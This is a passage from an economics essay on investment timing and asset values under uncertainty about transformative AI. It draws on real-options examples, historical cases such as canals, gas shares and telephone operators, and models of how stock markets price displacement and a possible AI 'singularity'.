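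When the arrival rate of transformative AI is uncertain, waiting provides evidence about it. The estimate may change slowly, though. In the earlier example, ten years without transformative AI lowered the estimated rate only from 5.5% to 3.5%.

### Buying a technology that keeps improving

A buyer may also wait because a better version is coming. Suppose a hospital can buy a diagnostic system for 1,000 that saves 150 a year. A successor at the same price will save 250 a year, and its arrival rate is λ. The hospital will want the successor even if it already owns the first system, since an extra 100 a year is worth 2,000 at a 5% discount rate. The first system is therefore worth buying only if it pays for itself before the successor arrives. Its savings until then have a present value of 150 ÷ (0.05 + λ), which is more than 1,000 if λ is below 10% a year. The hospital should buy now and upgrade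 later if λ is below that rate, and wait for the successor if λ is above it.

*Investment in technological innovations* (Grenadier and Weiss, 1997) models a sequence of innovations whose timing and profitability are both uncertain. *Technology Adoption under Uncertain Innovation Progress* (Roche, 2007) describes the four strategies that the model produces. A firm may buy every version, skip one and buy a later one, buy an early version and keep it, or wait for a new version and then buy the older one at a discount. The last strategy suits a buyer who has little use for the improvement. Firms in the model also learn from using a technology, so early adopters get more out of later versions. That gives the hospital a reason to buy a system that would not quite pay for itself.

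*Technological expectations and adoption of improved technology* (Balcer and Lippman, 1984) showed that a firm should buy the best available version once its own equipment has fallen far enough behind. It also showed that a lull in progress can make an old technology worth buying for the first time. For example, the hospital would wait if it thought λ was 12%, but the same system at the same price would become a good purchase if several years without a successor lowered its estimate to 8%.

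Similarly, in Roche's model, firms delay upgrading when progress is faster on average or more erratic, and they never buy the best technology at the moment of its release, when something better may soon follow. Farzin, Huisman and Kort (1998), in *Optimal Timing of Technology Adoption*, also found slower adoption than the net present value rule implies. They thought this applied only to a firm's last switch of technology, but according to Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, Ulrich Doraszelski later showed that a firm with several switches left should also wait longer than the rule implies.

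There is some evidence that buyers behave this way. Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, found empirical evidence that expected improvements influence them. Hoppe gives the example of the basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking that dates from 1949. No major US producer adopted it until 1964, and it accounted for only 12.2% of US steel capacity in 1968 but 80% in 1980. Doraszelski attributes the delay to firms waiting for the furnace to improve.

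Rapid progress in AI could therefore slow its adoption for a time. The effect should be weak for software that a hospital rents by the month and stronger for investments it can't recover, such as staff training, rebuilt record systems and new working routines.

### What waiting costs

Lost income is the easiest cost of waiting to calculate, and it depends on the kind of asset. A machine that lasts twenty years will last just as long if a firm buys it later, so delay mostly postpones the profit. But a career tends to end at about the same age whenever the training starts. Someone who puts off medical school for five years loses about five years of a doctor's income, and may also delay having children or settling in a city, which can be a loss that no discount rate captures.

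The opportunity may also close. Pindyck mentions patents and mineral leases that are about to expire, where the choice is nearly now or never and the ordinary net present value rule applies again. Suppose the owner in the one-year example might lose the site to another buyer while waiting. Waiting is still better unless the chance of losing it is above 29%, because a 71% chance of 453 is worth about 320, the value of committing now. The owner can therefore accept a fairly large risk of losing the site, but that margin would disappear quickly if the news took four years to arrive.

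Competition can lead firms to adopt a technology earlier or to wait longer. In one model that Hoppe describes, the first of two firms to adopt takes business from the other. Each firm tries to move before its rival, which brings adoption forward until being first is no more profitable than being second. In other models, the first adopter shows everyone whether the technology works. Each firm then prefers the others to move first, and a useful technology may go unused. A hospital considering AI diagnosis is probably closer to the second case, and two software companies competing to sell to it are closer to the first.

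### Renting, staging and other middle courses

Building and waiting are rarely the only choices. The following values are for the one-year example, assuming that the owner can't lose the site:

| Course of action | Value today |
|---|---|
| Build now | 320 |
| Wait a year, then build if the news is good | 453 |
| Spend 100 now on the site and foundations, then 900 if the news is good | 420 |
| Rent a similar building for a year at 60, then decide | 473 |
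| Build now with a convertible design that costs 20 more | 480 |

Staging means dividing a project so that the owner can stop partway. *Real Options*, a primer, treats each stage as an option on the stages that follow. Being able to stop early is worth something only if new information arrives between payments. Building half now and half next year, at 500 each, would be worth 387, halfway between the values of building now and waiting. Paying now for just the site and foundations is worth less than waiting, unless the chance of losing the site is above about 7%. A student can stage an education by choosing a first year that counts towards several degrees, and a government can build a railway one section at a time.

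Renting lets the owner earn 80 while waiting. It also moves the risk of an empty building to the landlord, who will want to be paid for that. The rent of 60 is an assumption. If the rent were above 80, the owner would do better to wait without a building.

A break clause, which lets a tenant leave a lease early, is valuable only if the tenant can use it after the news arrives. A tenant might have a ten-year lease at 60 a year on a building that earns them 80 this year and then either 80 or 20 a year, with the same probabilities as before. If the news comes in a year, the right to leave then is worth 85 to the tenant, and the right to leave after five years is worth 43. If the news takes five years, the later right is still worth 43, but the earlier one is worth nothing because the tenant would have to use it before learning anything. A borrower's right to repay a mortgage early is a similar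 one-sided option.

A shorter lease also lets the tenant leave after bad news, but it doesn't protect the tenant from a rent increase after good news, as a longer lease would.

The convertible design assumes that if office demand collapses, the building can become flats earning 50 a year with no further conversion cost. This raises the value in the bad state enough to make building now worthwhile. Waiting would be worth only 462, even if the owner could also use the same design after bad news. But the design works only if people still want flats in the same place after the event that empties the offices. In a city of law firms, AI might weaken demand for both.

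### Does opacity itself deter investment?

Toby Stuart, a business professor at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Harvard Business Review* in April 2026 that people may hold back from long investments simply because they can't see far enough ahead. The option models support only part of this argument. Bernanke wrote that uncertainty "which is not likely to be shortly reduced" does not affect the decision to invest. With a 30% chance of the bad state, the owner of the building should wait if the owner will learn the answer within four years and build if it will take five or more. If it will take thirteen years or more, building at once is better whatever the chance of the bad state.

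Uncertainty can still stop investment when people expect it to be resolved. Bernanke gives the example of an energy-importing economy after exporters form a new cartel. Firms can build equipment that either uses a lot of energy or saves it. Both options look better than leaving the money idle, yet investment can collapse while firms wait to learn how long the cartel will last. Companies choosing between offices for people and computing for AI could be in a similar position.

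Stuart's argument is stronger as a description of behaviour than as advice. Many people prefer a gamble with known odds to one with unknown odds, even when nothing suggests that the unknown odds are worse. A bank with that preference may refuse a thirty-year loan even if no useful news is due. Waiting for news and disliking unknown odds should lead to different behaviour. Investors who are waiting for news should hold back most when an answer seems close and return once they have it. Investors who dislike unknown odds should avoid long commitments for as long as the odds stay unknown, and shorter contracts should attract them even when they expect to learn nothing before the contracts end.

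### When the probabilities are in dispute

The calculations so far use a 30% chance of the bad state, but a lender, an owner and a tenant may never agree on such a number. Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, needs no probabilities. Regret is the difference between what a choice earns in a given future and what the best choice would have earned there. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. These are the regrets for the building if the news takes five years:

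| Choice | Regret in the good state | Regret in the bad state | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0 | 307 | 307 |
| Wait five years | 147 | 0 | 147 |
| Never build | 680 | 0 | 680 |

Minimax regret favors waiting, although building was slightly better at a 30% chance of the bad state. With two serious options and two futures, the rule leads to the same choice as treating the futures as equally likely. An owner with good reason to think the bad state is unlikely would be ignoring that knowledge by using the rule.

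Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the rule's recommendation. Suppose the owner could build a tower that gains 880 in the good state and loses 700 in the bad one. The best result in the good state is now 880, so the largest regret from waiting rises to 347, while the largest regret from building the offices stays at 307. The rule now recommends building the offices. Many decision theorists regard such reversals as a serious fault, since the option of a tower gives the owner no new information about offices.

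Robust decision making, a method developed at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, makes more use of what people do know. Analysts test several plans against many possible futures, find the conditions in which each plan fails, and revise the plans to fail less often or less badly. After that, they ask how likely those conditions would have to be to change the decision. Suppose people's estimates of the chance of the bad state range from 10% to 30%. If the news is a year away, they should all wait, and if it is at least five years away, they should all build. Their disagreement affects the decision only if the news is two to four years away, so they would do better to debate when the news will arrive than how likely the bad state is.

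The main objection to the method is that someone has to choose which futures to test. If offices are at least half full in all of them, a plan that fails in an empty city will look robust. Analysts also tend to bring probabilities back in when they decide which failures to take seriously. A critic might reasonably say it would be more honest to state a range of probabilities at the start.

An adaptive plan sets out in advance what evidence will change the decision. For example, the owner might secure the site now, build if local office vacancy stays below 10% for two years, and sell if it goes above 20% or if five years pass without a decision. Fixing the triggers beforehand makes it harder to explain away bad news later, and the deadline stops a temporary delay from becoming permanent. Good triggers are observable, hard to manipulate and early enough to leave time to act. An ordinary recession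 will sometimes push vacancy past a low threshold for selling, but vacancy may reach a high threshold too late. Because prices can move on expectations alone, an owner who waits for the vacancy figures may have to sell after much of the loss has occurred.

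## What happened to long-lived assets after earlier general-purpose technologies?

The office building in the earlier examples drops in value in a single day, to a figure chosen for convenience. Records from the spread of railways and electricity show how much some actual assets lost or gained in value, how long that took and who bore the losses. The worst losses were larger than in those examples, but they took decades. Some of the quickest losses fell on people who had backed the new technology.

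### Canals and turnpikes after the railways

The Loughborough Canal paid the highest dividends of any canal in England. As Taylor reports in *The Loughborough Canal and the Greatest 70 Shares in History*, its shares reached £5,000 each in 1824, when the yearly dividend was £200. Railways began to compete with it in the 1830s, and by the 1860s the dividend had fallen to £20 and the share price to £210.

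The price fell by 96% and the dividend by 90%. Buyers had paid 25 times the dividend in 1824 but only 10.5 times in the 1860s, presumably because they expected the dividend to keep shrinking. If they still discounted future dividends at 4% a year, a price of £210 is consistent with either a dividend that shrinks by about 5.5% a year or a steady dividend with a 5.5% chance each year of ending for good.

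Counting dividends, even someone who bought at the peak lost much less than 96%. If the dividend fell in a straight line from £200 to £20 over forty years, the dividends and the final share price were worth about £2,600 in 1824 at a 4% discount rate, just over half of what the buyer paid. The original investors, who had put in about £143 a share in the 1770s, had already made large profits before the first train ran.

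However, Arnold and McCartney (2011) warn in *Veritable gold mines before the arrival of railway competition* that dividends in this period were not always a good guide to earnings, because of how companies reported their finances. Loughborough is also an extreme case, and most canals had less to lose.

Canal companies usually responded to a competing railway by cutting their tolls by 30% to 50%, according to Tring Local History Museum's *The Grand Junction Canal*. Traffic often grew, but revenue fell, so the companies cut staff and maintenance and sold assets. The Grand Junction Canal's toll revenue peaked in 1836. The museum says the company lowered its tolls in 1837, a year before the London and Birmingham Railway opened, because it expected competition.

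A toll cut could wipe out the shareholders' income while leaving lenders unharmed. Suppose a canal collects 100 in tolls, spends 40 on upkeep and owes 30 in interest, which leaves 30 for shareholders. If it cuts tolls by 40% and traffic grows by 20%, revenue falls to 72. Lenders still receive their 30, but shareholders are left with 2. If revenue then falls by more than 2, the canal can't pay its interest in full without neglecting its upkeep.

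The Kennet and Avon Canal never paid a dividend above 3.75%. The Great Western Railway opened alongside it in 1841, bought it in 1852 for a fraction of what it had cost to build, and raised the canal's tolls. Traffic fell from about 361,000 tons in 1848 to 211,000 in 1868, and the canal made no profit after 1876. The Bridgewater Canal, which linked Manchester to the docks at Runcorn, improved its service and stayed profitable until the Manchester Ship Canal Company bought it in 1885.

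A canal could also lose trade because of high tolls elsewhere on the route. The toll on iron carried by water from South Staffordshire to London was 4s 6d a ton. A railway company controlled ten miles of the route and took 1s 6d of that, while the independent canals shared 3s for the other 146 miles. The railway company charged about seven times as much per mile as the independent canals, which made the whole route more expensive.

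Stagecoach operators disappeared much faster than canals, going out of business or becoming feeder services almost as soon as a competing railway opened. This was probably because a coach owner had to keep buying feed and horses, whereas a canal company had already paid to dig its canal. An asset like a canal is worth keeping open as long as revenue covers the running costs, even if the owners never recover what they spent building it.

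Turnpike trusts, which maintained roads, had borrowed against their future tolls. In October 1836 The Spectator, a London weekly, reported a parliamentary committee's finding that most of the trusts were insolvent, with debts of at least £9 million. Interest on 173 trusts was between three and sixty years overdue, though most trusts in the early nineteenth century did pay their investors 4.5% to 5% a year. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway had opened only six years before the report, so railways can't have caused much of the insolvency, and turnpike debt is poor evidence of their effect. It does show that lenders who are promised fixed payments still depend on the borrower's income.

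People who shipped goods gained from this competition. Bogart, in *The Transport Revolution in Industrializing Britain*, finds that real freight charges fell by 95% between 1700 and 1870. Better roads and the canals themselves produced part of that fall.

### A false alarm in gas shares

By the 1870s gas companies looked as safe as canals once had. The Spectator wrote on 12 October 1878 that trustees who held gas shares saw no point in selling them. That week investors read that Thomas Edison had found a way to divide electric light among many small lamps, at a twentieth of the cost of gas. Gouraud had already telegraphed Edison on 7 October about a panic in gas shares. The Spectator reported that many of them fell by 5% to 10%, and it expected the revolution in lighting to take "at least two years".

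In 1877, news of a Russian engineer's electric lamp lowered the price of most gas shares by about a twelfth, and The Spectator reported that one company's shares had fallen by 16%. After the 1878 panic, prices were recovering within months. Shares fell by another 5% to 10% when Edison demonstrated a working lamp around the end of 1879, a drop The Spectator called "a trifle".

In June 1883 the Gas Light and Coke Company of London had the twelfth-highest market value of 1,197 British-quoted companies, according to Kennedy and Delargy's *Shorting the Future* (2020). The Open University's *It's 1892, and the future's bright for gas lighting* (2017) reprints a report of the company's meeting in February 1892, at which the directors recommended a dividend of 12%. Gas revenue had fallen by only 5% in two years around Piccadilly and Bond Street, an area the directors believed had more electric lighting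 than anywhere else in the world. Fewer than 1.25% of the company's customers used electric light. The chairman concluded that electric light was a luxury for people who didn't much care what it cost.

He was wrong about lighting, but the company adapted and stayed in business until the government nationalised it in 1949. In 1880 The Spectator had already suggested that gas companies could survive by selling cheaper gas for heating.

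The sellers of 1878 may not have been foolish. At a discount rate of 5%, a steady income that will stop in 47 years is worth about 10% less than one that continues forever, and one that will stop in 61 years is worth about 5% less. An 11% chance that the income will stop in two years also lowers its value by about 10%, and a 6% chance lowers it by about 5%. The fall in price alone therefore doesn't show whether investors expected gas to decline slowly or thought there was a small chance of imminent ruin.

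### Losses on the winning side

Investors who expected electricity to succeed could still lose most of their money. According to *The False Start* (Kennedy and Delargy, 2025), investors put £2.2 million in cash into 39 British electrical ventures in 1882, while Edison raised only about £370,000 before 1886. Shares in Hammond Electric Light and Power fell from £12 in June 1882 to £3 by the end of the year.

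Hammond had bought its rights from Anglo-American Brush, the most prominent of the new companies. In August Brush's directors spent the cash from such sales on a special dividend and on bonuses for themselves. Many shareholders had paid only part of the price of their shares and were legally bound to pay the rest on demand. In December the directors demanded money from these shareholders to repay undisclosed bank loans. The directors and their allies owed nothing more because their own shares were fully paid. By early 1884, shares on which investors had paid £8 were selling for £1.

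Kennedy and Delargy blame the crash mainly on Brush's management. An investor who was right about electricity could still have done much better by waiting. Local authorities bought out fourteen private electrical companies before 1914, and *Shorting the Future* puts their average return to shareholders at 12.8% a year. *The Economist* had written in December 1882 that electrical investment would eventually pay, though probably not for that year's eager buyers.

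Railway shareholders had similar trouble. In *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain* (2015), Campbell and Turner link the network's expansion in the mid-1840s to a large loss of shareholder value. They argue that established companies built new routes to defend their positions, and that not building while competitors expanded might have been worse. In *How Good Was the Profitability of British Railways, 1870-1912?* (2009), Mitchell, Chambers and Crafts found that British railways generally earned less than their cost of capital after the mid-1870s.

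### Land that railways reached

Owners of American farmland gained from railways without having to choose the right railway company. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016) studied the growth of the rail network between 1870 and 1890. They calculated the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties to measure each county's "market access", which rises as it becomes cheaper to reach places with many buyers. A county could gain market access from a line built hundreds of miles away if its crops travelled along that line.

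In an earlier version of their paper, Donaldson and Hornbeck estimated that a 10% improvement in market access raised a county's farmland values by about 11%. They then used a trade model to estimate the effect of removing all railways in 1890. In the published article, the total value of American farmland falls by 60%, which implies that railways had made it worth about two and a half times what it would have been without them. The earlier version put the fall at 64%, and estimated that extending the canals would have made up only 13% of the loss and improving country roads only 20%.

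Cheaper freight raised land values because the supply of land within reach of the same markets was fixed. Railway companies, by contrast, faced potential competition from anyone who could lay track. The gain went to people who owned the land before its price rose, since someone who bought a farm in 1890 paid a price that already reflected the benefit of the railway.

### Houses in shrinking cities

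A house combines land, which can gain value, with a structure that lasts a long time. In *Urban Decline and Durable Housing*, Glaeser and Gyourko (2005) explain why this makes urban decline very different from growth in reverse. In their model, people move between cities until wages plus local amenities, minus housing costs, leave them equally well off everywhere.

Suppose a house in a city sells for $200,000, which is also what it costs to build. If wages fall by $3,000 a year, housing has to become $3,000 a year cheaper or people will leave. If buyers want a 5% yearly return, that lowers the price by $60,000, to $140,000. Builders stop work because a new house would sell for less than it costs to build. The existing houses stay occupied at the lower price, so the population shrinks only as houses wear out. If wages rise by $3,000 instead, builders keep adding houses at around $200,000 each,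 and the city grows without becoming much more expensive.

Glaeser and Gyourko compared these predictions with data from 321 American cities between 1970 and 2000. When a city's population shrank over a decade, each extra 1% lost was associated with a 1.8% fall in real house prices, while each extra 1% gained in a growing city was associated with a rise of only 0.23%. In the cities with suitable data, owners valued 42% of single-family homes in 1980 at less than the cost of building them. The share was at least two-thirds in Flint and Gary, two old manufacturing cities.

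Population and prices affect each other, so those figures don't show which caused which. Glaeser and Gyourko therefore also used winter temperature, which housing markets don't affect. People cared about it more as incomes rose and air conditioning improved. Among warmer cities, an extra 16 degrees Fahrenheit in January went with about 11% more population growth per decade. Among colder cities, temperature made almost no difference to population but a larger difference to house prices. This pattern fits the model, but the evidence for a difference between the two groups is weaker for prices than for population.

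Urban decline also tends to continue. A city that lost an extra 1% of its people in one decade lost about another 1% in the next. Baltimore, Detroit and six other large cities shrank in every decade from 1950 to 2000, but all eight were still large in 2000. Graduates tended to leave shrinking cities, while cheap houses attracted people with weaker job prospects. Cheap housing partly made up for renters' lower wages, while owners bore the fall in house prices.

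The building costs in this comparison exclude land, so where a house sells for less than it would cost to build, the land under it adds almost nothing to its price. Scarcity alone therefore doesn't protect the value of land. Land gains value when a technology brings buyers or high wages within reach, and it can lose nearly all its value when they go elsewhere. Building rules also affect prices. Along the Californian coast, where they limit new construction, rising demand raised prices far more than population.

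### Telephone operators and the women who came after them

In 1920 about 2% of American working women were telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, then began replacing them with dial telephones and mechanical switches, one city at a time. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses this staggered rollout to follow the operators and the younger women who might have taken their jobs.

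Preparing a telephone exchange took two or three years, but the changeover itself took minutes. Afterward, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 in a city fell by 50% to 80%.

Feigenbaum and Gross traced operators from one census to the next, using family trees to follow women who had changed their names at marriage. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhood. Operators were always more likely than these neighbours to be operators ten years later, and the arrival of dial reduced that difference:

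| Age at the first census | Extra chance of being an operator ten years later, without dial | Reduction where dial arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 16–20 | 17 points | 5 points |
| 21–25 | 25 points | 7–8 points |
| 26 and over | 40 points | 12–14 points |

The reduction was roughly a third in every age group, but it was largest in absolute terms for older operators because far more of them would otherwise have stayed. Operators in these cities were also less likely to be working ten years later, and those who worked were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. In a government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities, 51 had jobs a year later, 18 of them with the telephone company. Many had been unemployed in between and then earned less.

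Young women who reached working age after the change were about as likely to have jobs as those in cities without dial. More of them became typists, secretaries and waitresses. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross also found no sign that wages fell much, although the wage data are thin. The recovery was weaker in cities that depended on manufacturing and in places where the Depression had reduced demand.

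### Why exchanges and factories took so long

Inventors first developed mechanical telephone switching in the 1880s, but AT&T began adopting it only in the late 1910s, so an operator who heard about it at the start could have had a full career at the switchboard. About 32% of telephones on AT&T's network had dials in 1930 and 60% in 1940, and the last ones changed over in 1978. Similar places also changed over at very different times. The Massachusetts mill towns of Lawrence and Lowell are ten miles apart, but Lawrence switched to dial in December 1924 and Lowell in March 1939.

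Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, ask why AT&T took nearly a century to automate the work of its telephone operators. They conclude that automation could start only once the company and the machines had been adapted to each other, because nearly every other part of the business depended on how operators worked. Even then, automation was profitable only in larger markets until the equipment improved or smaller markets grew.

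Paul David described a similar delay in factories in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In steam-powered factories, one engine drove all the machines through overhead shafts and belts. Many owners at first used electric motors to turn the same shafts, which saved little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because builders could then lay out a factory on one floor around the flow of work. Owners of serviceable steam-age factories had little reason to abandon them, so the new layout spread mostly as firms built new plants. In the United States, the large productivity gains came only in the 1920s, about forty years after the first electric power stations.

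### How much of this applies to AI?

These cases provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated cases would, because some involve the same technology. Railways affected both canals and American farmland, and electricity affected both gas companies and steam-driven factories. Anything peculiar to railways, such as their need for land and Acts of Parliament, therefore affects more than one case.

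In most earlier transitions, people could tell which service would lose before they could tell when. By 1878 it was reasonable to expect electric light to replace gas light eventually, but that wasn't enough to value a gas company, which could find other uses for its pipes, or an electrical company, which could fail before the market grew. Similarly, a correct forecast that AI will do most legal research may be little help in valuing a law firm or the building it rents.

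The slow decline in income helped owners who had little debt. A canal shareholder could collect dividends for decades, and a gas shareholder had time to sell. An owner who had borrowed most of the purchase price would have kept owing interest as income fell, and might have had to sell long before the asset stopped being useful. Even if AI reduces an asset's income just as slowly, an owner whose debt falls due early could still be ruined.

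AI may also move faster than dial service did, which required new equipment in every exchange and a new telephone in every home. A company can give an AI system to all its staff in a day, and METR has found that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles in well under a year. But the obstacles inside AT&T were mostly organisational, and hospitals and insurers have many obstacles of that kind. Change could be quickest where new firms can be built around AI from the start, as new factories were built around electric motors.

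The more serious difference is probably the range of work AI could do. Young women who could no longer become operators could become typists, because mechanical switches couldn't type. An AI system that can answer calls may also be able to type letters, keep accounts and write code, so the jobs that would normally absorb displaced workers could shrink at the same time. The evidence from dial telephones can't rule this out, because Feigenbaum and Gross compared cities that had switched to dial with cities that hadn't, and that comparison can't detect a loss that hits every city at once.

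They argue that operators lost their jobs more abruptly than people in most occupations now at risk, and that few single uses of AI would affect a group as large. But they published this in February 2024, two years before METR measured an AI time horizon of about 12 hours. Operators had also trained for much less time than doctors or lawyers do, and with turnover of up to 40% a year, many would soon have left anyway. People who study for eight years to enter a profession and expect to stay in it for thirty-five have more to lose.

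Finally, the surviving records are a biased sample. Price histories are easiest to find for companies that lasted or were famous, such as Gas Light and Coke and the Loughborough Canal, which makes old assets look more durable than they were. But historians also choose technologies that turned out to matter. Their studies rarely include owners who sold in fear of an invention that then failed, so the cases probably exaggerate how often early alarm was justified.

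## How do stock and credit markets price the risk of obsolescence?

Investors set share prices before anyone knows whether a new technology will succeed, so these prices are less affected by hindsight than the historical cases. But they are hard to interpret because the stock market includes only public companies, and the companies that will gain most from a technology may not be public yet.

### Why good news can lower a stock market

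Suppose a country's listed companies together earn 100 a year. At a discount rate of 5%, they are worth 2,000. Investors then learn that in ten years a new technology will double the country's total profits, but new companies will earn three-quarters of them. The old companies will earn 50 a year from then on, so their value falls immediately by 31%, to 1,386. The present value of all future profits, including those of companies not yet founded, rises by 61%.

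Greenwood and Jovanovic (1999), in *The IT Revolution and the Stock Market*, argued that information technology had this effect in the United States. American shares were worth 113% of GDP in 1968 and 45% in 1974. They stayed near that level for ten years, then rose to 132% by 1996 (Jovanovic, *Technology and the Stock Market*, 2000). Companies already listed in 1968 contributed less than a fifth of the rise after 1981. The rest came from companies that listed later, such as Microsoft, which went public in 1986.

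Jovanovic argues against the usual explanation for the crash, the 1973 oil shock, because shares in industries that used a lot of oil fell no further than others, while industries that used a lot of information technology did worst. Households also kept spending despite their losses, as they might if they expected higher incomes later. Between 1974 and 1982, shares in small companies outperformed the S&P 500 index of large ones by a factor of nearly four, which Jovanovic attributes to large companies resisting the new technology.

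The timing is a weakness in this argument. *The Information Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* (Hobijn and Jovanovic, 2000) assumes that investors saw the revolution coming by early 1973, soon after Intel developed its second computer chip, but the decline had begun in the late 1960s. The paper also has to assume that takeovers worked badly until the mid-1980s, since otherwise buyers could have acquired the slow companies and modernised them sooner.

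Other economists have also predicted an initial fall in the market, using different models. Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, note that a model by John Laitner and Dmitriy Stolyarov produces one. In Manuelli's *Technological Change, the Labor Market, and the Stock Market*, wages at existing firms fall along with share prices before the technology is available, because the firms expect lower profits and invest less.

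Old companies' share of the stock market also shrinks in quieter times. Jovanovic found that American companies listed before 1935 lost 2.2% of their share each year until the early 1970s, and 3.4% a year after 1974. At the first rate, their share halves in 31 years, and at the second, in 20. The companies could still have been growing, since the whole market was, but an investor who held only these companies would have owned a shrinking part of the economy.

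### Uncertainty that raises prices and later lowers them

Shares in companies that use a new technology often soar and then crash. Pástor and Veronesi showed that rational investors could produce this pattern, which many economists attribute to irrational enthusiasm.

In their model, a few small companies try out a technology while everyone else watches. Nobody knows how much it would raise productivity. If the estimated gain becomes high enough, the whole economy adopts the technology and can't go back.

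At first, uncertainty raises the small companies' value, because growth compounds. If profits have an even chance of growing by 10% a year or not at all, they will on average be 3.9 times as large after twenty years, compared with 2.7 times if they are certain to grow by 5% a year. Investors don't demand much compensation for this risk, because the companies are a tiny part of their wealth.

As adoption becomes likely, investors discount the companies' profits at a higher rate, because if the technology then disappoints, the companies' shares will fall just as everyone becomes poorer. The higher discount rate eventually outweighs the good news about the technology.

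Pástor and Veronesi work out the size of this effect at the moment of decision. Expected profits are nearly the same just above the threshold for adoption as just below it, but adoption multiplies the value of the new companies by

exp(−γA²σ²)

where σ is the remaining uncertainty about the yearly productivity gain, A is roughly the number of years over which the gain can build up, and γ is again how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. Their simulation uses a γ of 4 and implies an A of about 18. With a σ of 2 percentage points, the new companies would be worth 41% less if the economy adopted their technology than if it narrowly rejected it.

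The simulation was run 50,000 times, with about a 2% chance of adoption at the start. In the runs that ended in adoption, the new companies' market value rose and then fell. On the average path, their ratio of market value to book value dropped by 2.9 over five years. In 5% of these runs, it dropped by more than 7.8. Investors in the model never expect a crash. Crashes look typical to someone who studies only the rare technologies that the whole economy adopted, as historians tend to do.

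The internet boom fits many of the model's predictions. Between 1997 and 2002, the volatility of the technology-heavy NASDAQ index tripled and its beta, which measures how strongly it moves with the whole market, doubled. Prices reached their lowest point in 2002, and American productivity growth then sped up sharply. In the 1850s, the beta of railway shares also rose, and their prices fell further than those of other shares. However, the dates of large-scale adoption (2002 and about 1857) come largely from the model itself, which weakens the test. The irrational explanation would also predict high volatility in a crash, so the rise in beta is probably the better evidence.

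If Pástor and Veronesi are right, AI shares could crash because investors have become confident that the whole economy will depend on AI, not only because they have lost faith in it.

### Paying for protection against displacement

Everyone in Pástor and Veronesi's model shares equally in the economy's wealth. In *Displacement risk and asset returns*, Gârleanu, Panageas and Kogan (2012) instead model separate generations of workers and investors. Innovation cuts existing firms' profits and makes older workers' skills less valuable, while much of the gain goes to people who have not yet entered the economy. Investors can't insure themselves against this displacement risk because they can't buy shares in companies that don't exist yet. They will therefore pay more for listed shares that do well when they are displaced, and accept a lower average return on them. Gârleanu and colleagues estimated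 the size of the risk from differences in consumption between generations, and found support for the model.

Owning the innovating company may not be enough either. In Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman's *Left Behind* (2021), part of the gain from innovation goes to the innovators rather than to shareholders. Gârleanu, Panageas and colleagues point out in *Drifting apart* (2015) that much of the growth in total stock market value comes from new firms, and that a small part of the population receives the gains from creating them. A stock index can therefore rise while people who own only the older companies in it lose money.

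Chen applies this theory to the AI breakthrough described earlier, which Chen calls a "singularity". AI shares initially pay 15% of all dividends, and other listed shares pay the rest. In an ordinary year, dividends and consumption both grow by 2%. With a discount for impatience of 4% a year and a γ of 4, next year's dividend is worth 0.96 × 1.02⁻³, or about 0.905, times this year's. Adding up the values of all future dividends gives both kinds of share a price of 0.905 ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 9.5, times the current dividend.

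Now add a 1% yearly chance of a singularity. As in the earlier example, it makes an extra dollar worth about 3.16 times as much to the household, which ends up poorer although total dividends rise by 50%. AI shares' part of all dividends jumps from 15% to 32%, so their dividends grow to 3.2 times what they were. Other shares' part falls from 85% to 68%, but of a larger total, so their dividends still grow to 1.2 times what they were. For the other shares, the value of next year's dividend becomes

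0.905 × (0.99 + 0.01 × 3.16 × 1.2) = 0.930

times this year's, and their price rises to 13.3 times the dividend.

AI shares rise much further because they pay far more when the household is poor. Their price is harder to calculate because each singularity leaves them less room to grow. If every singularity multiplied their dividends by 3.2, they would sell for about 76 times dividends. With smaller later jumps, the multiple is 26.5.

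Chen's results are below, with a first row worked out from the same formula:

| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares | Other shares | AI shares if 20% of singularities cause extinction | Other shares if 20% cause extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 10.2 | 9.7 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 13.8 | 10.6 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 20.5 | 12.0 |

The figures are prices as multiples of the yearly dividend. The risk of extinction lowers the price of AI shares more than the price of other shares, because more of AI shares' value comes from singularities that people survive.

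Fear of AI raises the price of the other shares too, because the household wants anything that pays out after a singularity. In this model, even the losing companies pay higher dividends then than before. Their price would fall below 9.5 only if a singularity cut their dividends by more than about 68%. Chen's model is therefore about households losing their place in the economy, and it is of little use for understanding a company whose product becomes obsolete.

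Expensive AI shares are also weak evidence that investors are buying insurance against displacement. Chen notes that the NASDAQ has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but acknowledges that faster earnings growth explains part of the difference. In the model, a 1% chance of a singularity makes AI shares twice as expensive relative to dividends as other shares. Investors who ignored displacement would pay the same premium if they expected AI companies' dividends to grow about 3.6% a year faster than other companies' forever.

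A credible promise to tax AI owners and compensate everyone else would also lower the price of AI shares, even if nobody's forecast of AI changed, because the premium exists only when households can't insure themselves in other ways.

Chen had AI agents write most of the paper and lists several faults in it, including missing literature. Chen also says that a proposition about when households would choose to block AI development is incorrect as written but holds if the model leaves out extinction. The share prices above don't depend on that proposition.

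### The fall in software shares

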